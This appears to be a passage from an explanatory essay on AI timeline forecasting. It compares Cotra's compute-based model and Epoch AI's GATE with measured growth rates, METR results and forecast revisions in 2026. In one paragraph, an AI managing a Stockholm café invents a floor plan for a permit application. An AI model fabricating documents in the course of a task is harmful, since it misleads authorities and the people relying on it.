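Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If a government restricts AI in 2028 and no automated coder exists by 2030, nobody can say whether Halstead's 60% was too high. The condition is also vague. A law that slows AI violates it, but the update does not specify whether a company's voluntary safety pause or a collapse in investment would too.

Headline dates can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates apply only if most of the survey's panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, to which each group gives an 80% chance. The experts' probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, not 50%. Their conditional 75% date is 2065, so their overall probability reaches 50% in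 about 2058, roughly eight years later than the forecast suggests if the condition is left out.

### Modelling the missing factor: GATE

A forecaster can also add what is missing to the model, as Davidson did with AI that speeds up AI research. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) goes further and links compute to the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more compute.

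In Cotra's model, spending follows a fixed schedule. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to give the average household the best stream of consumption over time. The planner also divides compute between training AI and running it. Building chip factories and data centres faster costs disproportionately more, so money cannot turn into compute instantly. Epoch AI also replaces Cotra's single transformative model with a gradual rise in the share of tasks that AI can do:

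share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C / C₀) / Δ

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, with an allowance for extra run-time compute. C₀ is the level at which the share of tasks AI could automate begins to rise from its starting value, f₀, and Δ is the number of orders of magnitude between C₀ and the compute needed for full automation. If f₀ is 10%, C₀ is 10^28 FLOP and Δ is 4, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP could automate 55% of tasks, and one trained with 10^32 FLOP could automate all of them.

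Users can switch on further factors. One setting makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, since much of the gain from a company's discovery goes to its competitors. Another limits the size of training runs to represent regulation. A third makes investors unsure how far automation will go. They might think AI is equally likely to level off at 30%, 60% or 100% of tasks. Once AI passes 30%, they rule out the first possibility and consider the other two equally likely. Until then, their doubts lower investment and delay automation.

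This last setting represents only the planner's uncertainty. Epoch AI assumes that the curve reaching full automation is always the true one, even though the planner considers others possible. GATE can therefore represent a delay caused by investors' fear that scaling will fail, but not a lasting halt caused by scaling actually failing.

Epoch AI reports that even under cautious assumptions, the model's economy can afford enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Its growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Actual capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Cotra's fixed spending schedule leaves out how investors respond to AI's success, but adding that response produced a much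 larger error in the opposite direction, at least at the start.

GATE also still leaves out many of the factors that are missing from Cotra's model.

| Left out of GATE | Likely effect on its forecasts |
|---|---|
| Supply, cost and quality of training data | Automation too early |
| Robots and other equipment that AI needs for physical work | Growth too early |
| Laws that reserve occupations such as judge or lawyer for people | Growth too early |
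| Electricity and chip-making limits beyond the general cost of building quickly | Automation too early |
| Technological progress outside AI | Growth too slow |
| New methods that open up new abilities without saving compute | Either way |
| Competition between AI companies | Unclear |

The effect of new methods is uncertain because *GATE* treats all algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute. Some discoveries reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, while others make new ones possible. Delays in moving data between chips may also severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP, and adding chips cannot remove those delays.

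An explicit model reveals assumptions that stay hidden in forecasts based on judgement, since anyone can change a parameter and rerun the model. But a long list of parameters can make a forecast look better supported than it is. *GATE* acknowledges that there is little evidence for several important parameters, such as how much compute full automation would need. Epoch AI warns that some combinations of settings cause numerical errors that can be mistaken for predictions. It describes the results as forecasts conditional on AI improving only through more computation and better algorithms, rather than as its own forecasts.

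### Reading a published timeline

A reader can get most of the way to an all-things-considered forecast by taking a published timeline through four steps.

1. Identify the event. It may be that compute becomes affordable, that a company has a certain kind of AI, that people use it widely, or that the economy grows faster. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.
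2. Find the condition. Look for phrases such as "if AGI arrives" or "as fast as is technically feasible". If the forecaster gives no condition, check whether a war or a ban would change any of the inputs. If it wouldn't, the forecast assumes that neither happens.
3. Check what the inputs already include. A trend in how much AI helps programmers, for instance, needs a further correction only if data shortages or unreliable models are becoming a bigger problem.
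4. Decide which way each remaining omission pushes at the date in question. Delays and lasting halts lower the probability, and other routes raise it.

Here are the results for four of the forecasts above, read as forecasts of TAI.

| Published figure | Event | Assumed away or left out | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn (2022), median 2041 | TAI | Other routes to TAI | Slightly earlier |
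| Halstead (2026), 60% by January 2030 | An automated coder at a leading company | Government slowdowns, and the time from automated coding to economic change | Lower probability |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026), experts' median 2050 | Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists | The 20% chance that this does not happen before 2100 | Later, to about 2058 for AGI and probably later still for TAI |
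| GATE (2025), within two decades | Enough effective compute to automate most tasks | Data, robots, occupational rules and the failure of scaling | Later |

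## Whether the predicted bias appeared between 2020 and 2026

Cotra expected her 2020 model to overestimate the probability of TAI in the very short term, such as by 2025. TAI has not arrived. In April the IMF projected world economic growth of 3.1% for 2026, about a tenth of what her definition of TAI requires. Todd finds no large effect of AI on GDP or employment so far (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

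The absence of TAI so far is very weak evidence for her claim. In 2021 she read a probability of about 3% for TAI by 2026 from her spreadsheet. The chance of seeing no TAI by now was therefore 97% if the factors she left out make no difference, and 99% if they lower the true figure to 1%. A more useful test is to put the measured growth rates into the model and see how much of its error remains.

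### Growth rates, assumed and measured

In 2025 John Crox reviewed Davidson's extension of Cotra's model and compared both forecasters' assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Astral Codex Ten reports the results as yearly multiples. The 2.8 below is implied by the other two numbers in its column.

| Growth per year | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Measured by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
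| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The assumed 3.6-fold annual growth is higher than the 2.5-fold growth that Cotra's central trends give after 2025, probably because she expected spending to climb steeply until then. Over six years, 3.6-fold annual growth multiplies effective compute by about 2,200, while 10.7-fold growth multiplies it by about 1.5 million. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest probably comes from longer training runs, which neither forecaster included.

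Cotra's forecast of raw compute was good. Her central numbers make a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP affordable in 2025. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and 3.6-fold yearly growth from there gives about 2 × 10^26 by 2025. Her trends make about 7 × 10^26 affordable in 2026, when most Claude models used less than 10^26. Other companies may have trained larger models, but some developers clearly used less compute than she estimated they could afford. The chip shortage is one reason. She had left shortages out, so her forecast was slightly too high, as she predicted.

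### Why the estimate for algorithms was so low

Cotra wrote in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her starting estimate, that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 16 months, came from a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained six leading image classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. An older study of six fields suggested a halving time between 13 and 36 months.

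She then assumed progress would be slower than the fastest rate in either source, partly because nobody was yet working directly on training a transformative model, and partly because such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

A 16-month halving time is a gain of about 1.7 times a year, so Cotra's adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 explains about a third of the error. The choice of evidence explains the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching a 2012 classifier was an easy task with few improvements left to find. Epoch AI's estimate comes from language models and compares how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same performance.

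She made the adjustment to allow for obstacles outside the data, as forecasters do for wars or regulation, but it made the forecast worse. In 2022, Hobbhahn criticised the model for a related problem, its use of single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and chip prices. A range that included threefold yearly progress would have put more probability on early dates.

### The forecast with measured inputs

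When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to about 2030. The result applies to Cotra's forecast too, because Davidson's model sets the compute requirement by the same method, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains. But Crox also cut the requirement for AGI from 10^36 to about 10^32 effective FLOP, because AI could already do between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research.

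Cotra's own numbers give a similar date without that cut. Her medium-horizon anchor needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, 11 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. At 10.7-fold yearly growth, developers reach that amount in late 2030 instead of the mid-2040s. The final run would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, close to what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Algorithms would have to become more than 100,000 times as efficient as in 2020, slightly beyond the highest ceiling Cotra allowed, so the date would be later if her ceilings are right.

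The same method gives a corrected affordability curve. Measured growth implies a level of effective compute for each year. The table shows the later date at which Cotra's central trends would have reached that level, and the probability she published for that date.

| Year | Published curve | When her trends reach the same effective compute | Corrected curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3% | 2031 | 10% |
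| 2028 | about 5% | 2036 | 16% |
| 2030 | 8% | 2041 | 28% |

If the largest runs of 2026 used only 10^26 FLOP, the corrected figure for that year is about 7%. The later rows assume that growth continues at the measured pace.

Calling the corrected curve C\*, the model's total bias splits into two parts:

C − F = (C − C\*) + (C\* − F)

The first part is the error in the inputs, and the second is the effect of the omitted factors. The input error for 2030 is about −20 points, several times the size of the few points that data shortages, graders or safety tests each take off Cotra's published curve in the 2030s.

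The omissions may still be large, because the corrected curve is steeper and a delay therefore lowers it more. Two years of delay would lower Cotra's published figure for 2036 by about 2 points, but would lower the corrected figure for 2030 by about 12. A delay of four and a half years would lower the corrected figure for 2030 from 28% to Cotra's 8%. If the real delay is that long and no other route works first, Cotra's figure for 2030 is right only because two large errors cancel.

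### How much delay the record shows

The lifetime anchor has already failed, because effective compute passed its median of 10^28 FLOP in about 2024 and nobody has trained a transformative model. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, so its failure barely changes the forecast. The failure also leaves open whether compute was insufficient or something else was missing.

Cotra's H concerns training, whereas METR's time horizons measure finished models. Astral Codex Ten confuses the two when it argues that the shortest training horizons can be ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people seconds without being transformative. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do work that takes a person a day, which if anything suggests that training on short horizons produces more capable models than Cotra expected. Whether short horizons are ruled out matters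 little for the forecast date, since Astral Codex Ten finds that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates from Cotra's model.

AI capabilities have mostly run ahead of forecasts, whereas they should have fallen behind if omitted obstacles were holding them back. Todd scored his own predictions and those of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders against 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026.

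The forecasts that held up were about AI's effect on the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Most also expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But revenue grew much faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

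AI is also much weaker at messy work than at tasks with clear answers. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-defined professional tasks, AI graders prefer a person's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But when Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI hired staff and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. New cafés often lose money under human managers too, so this case is only suggestive. On AA-Briefcase, a test of month-long office projects, Fable met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks.

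This pattern fits Cotra's near-term claim if arrival means a change in economic growth. She expected reliability work and a lack of training on certain tasks to cause a delay. That delay appears as a gap between what models can do in tests and what businesses can hand over to them. The gap is much smaller inside AI companies, where the work is mostly code and experiments. There the omitted factors have probably made progress faster on balance, since AI now speeds up research and run-time reasoning has raised what a given model can do. Limited data did not stop pretraining, as OpenAI's loss figures show.

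### Cotra's own revisions

Cotra's 2020 model gave TAI an 8% chance by 2030 and a 15% chance by 2036, with a median of 2052. At the time, she thought the 2036 figure was at most about 5 points too high. By 2022, her own estimates were 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, with a median of about 2040.

Some of her reasons concerned things the forecasting model leaves out. In 2020 she had pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost anything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research and engineering would be enough, because faster AI progress would soon bring the rest. She also gave more weight to the money and research help that weaker AI systems could provide. Both changes moved her forecast earlier. A reader raised regulation, which would move it later, but she did not estimate its effect. Her remaining reasons were mainly about inputs and evidence, such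 as the continued success of larger models.

By March 2026, Ajeya Cotra thought the forecasts she had made in January for that year were too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had expected the best model's time horizon on METR's software tasks, at 50% reliability, to be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this to about 12 hours in March, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

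She had relied on a rule of thumb that time horizons double twice a year, which comes from the trend since 2019. Starting from five hours, that trend gives about 16 hours at the end of 2026, the faster trend since 2024 gives 43, and the trend of 2025 alone gives 54. Her 2020 error on algorithms was similar. Both errors came from using an older, slower record in place of recent progress at the frontier, not from wars, laws or shortages.

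Her next revision came from a factor her 2020 model omits, AI speeding up AI research. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this to estimate how much research labour has sped up. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling the overall pace means that algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

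Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's tenfold figure, though people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this feedback leads to superintelligence within a year. She considers her figure very uncertain, and although she works at METR, she had not seen the full report.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The METR report also changed other forecasters' predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027. They define this roughly as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, still gave even odds of this happening before 2029. They estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's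 version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The forecast depends heavily on how the group uses the report. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gives mid-2027, while extending staff's own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. Running the group's full model and keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate gives February 2027.

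| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, with no deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work, with no deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Plausible in 2028, but possibly the mid-2030s |
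| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

None of these events is TAI as Cotra defined it in 2020. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median wait. The gap between 2027 and 2050 is therefore partly due to the dates referring to different events. For example, a superhuman AI researcher might exist for years before the economy grew ten times faster.

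The short forecasts also rest on evidence that few people can examine. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then removed the most important evidence from the public report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could help competitors. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Critics add that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access.

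In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi worries that some forecasters are overreacting, and sees many of the changes to forecasts as late responses to evidence available months earlier. Forecasts have been unstable. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's group had just moved its date for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. The risk expert Malcolm Murray said then that many people had lengthened their timelines because AI's abilities were so uneven, and that real-world inertia would delay social change.

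Uneven ability remains the best argument for longer timelines. Wiblin points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. If the improvement is small, AI could become a superb programmer but remain a mediocre manager for years. Automating AI research may also need skills that current methods train badly, such as original insight. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model beat human research decisions 64% of the time, but the company had selected cases in which the researchers took a wrong turn. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, the model's idea was better only 20% of the time.

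A shortage of chips could also slow progress. Wiblin thinks a company that replaced all its researchers with AI might only double the speed of its research. Wiblin also expects AI to be using a huge fraction of the world's new chips and memory by 2030. Developers could then no longer expand by taking supply from phones, games and other computers, so training runs would grow more slowly.

### What is still untested

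The years to 2030 should test the near-term claim better than the last six have. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judges that current trends in compute, data, money and energy can continue until then. It names investor sentiment, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons for a change of pace. Cotra's 2020 model largely omits all of these, and only the automation of research would make TAI arrive sooner.

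A deliberate slowdown may also become more likely as forecast timelines shorten. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two and argues for slowing down now. If governments or companies agreed to slow down, a compute-only forecast would give too high a probability of transformative AI just when that probability was rising fastest.

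The long-term half of Cotra's claim, that her model's probabilities are too low for dates such as 2075, is untested. Researchers have not yet found the different path to TAI that she expected by then. If TAI arrives in the 2030s through large training runs, her model's 47% for 2050 will have been much too low, but the reason will be that she underestimated algorithmic progress, not that researchers found a different path. Testing the claim would require large training runs to stop producing better models, or to remain infeasible for decades, while researchers looked for another path.
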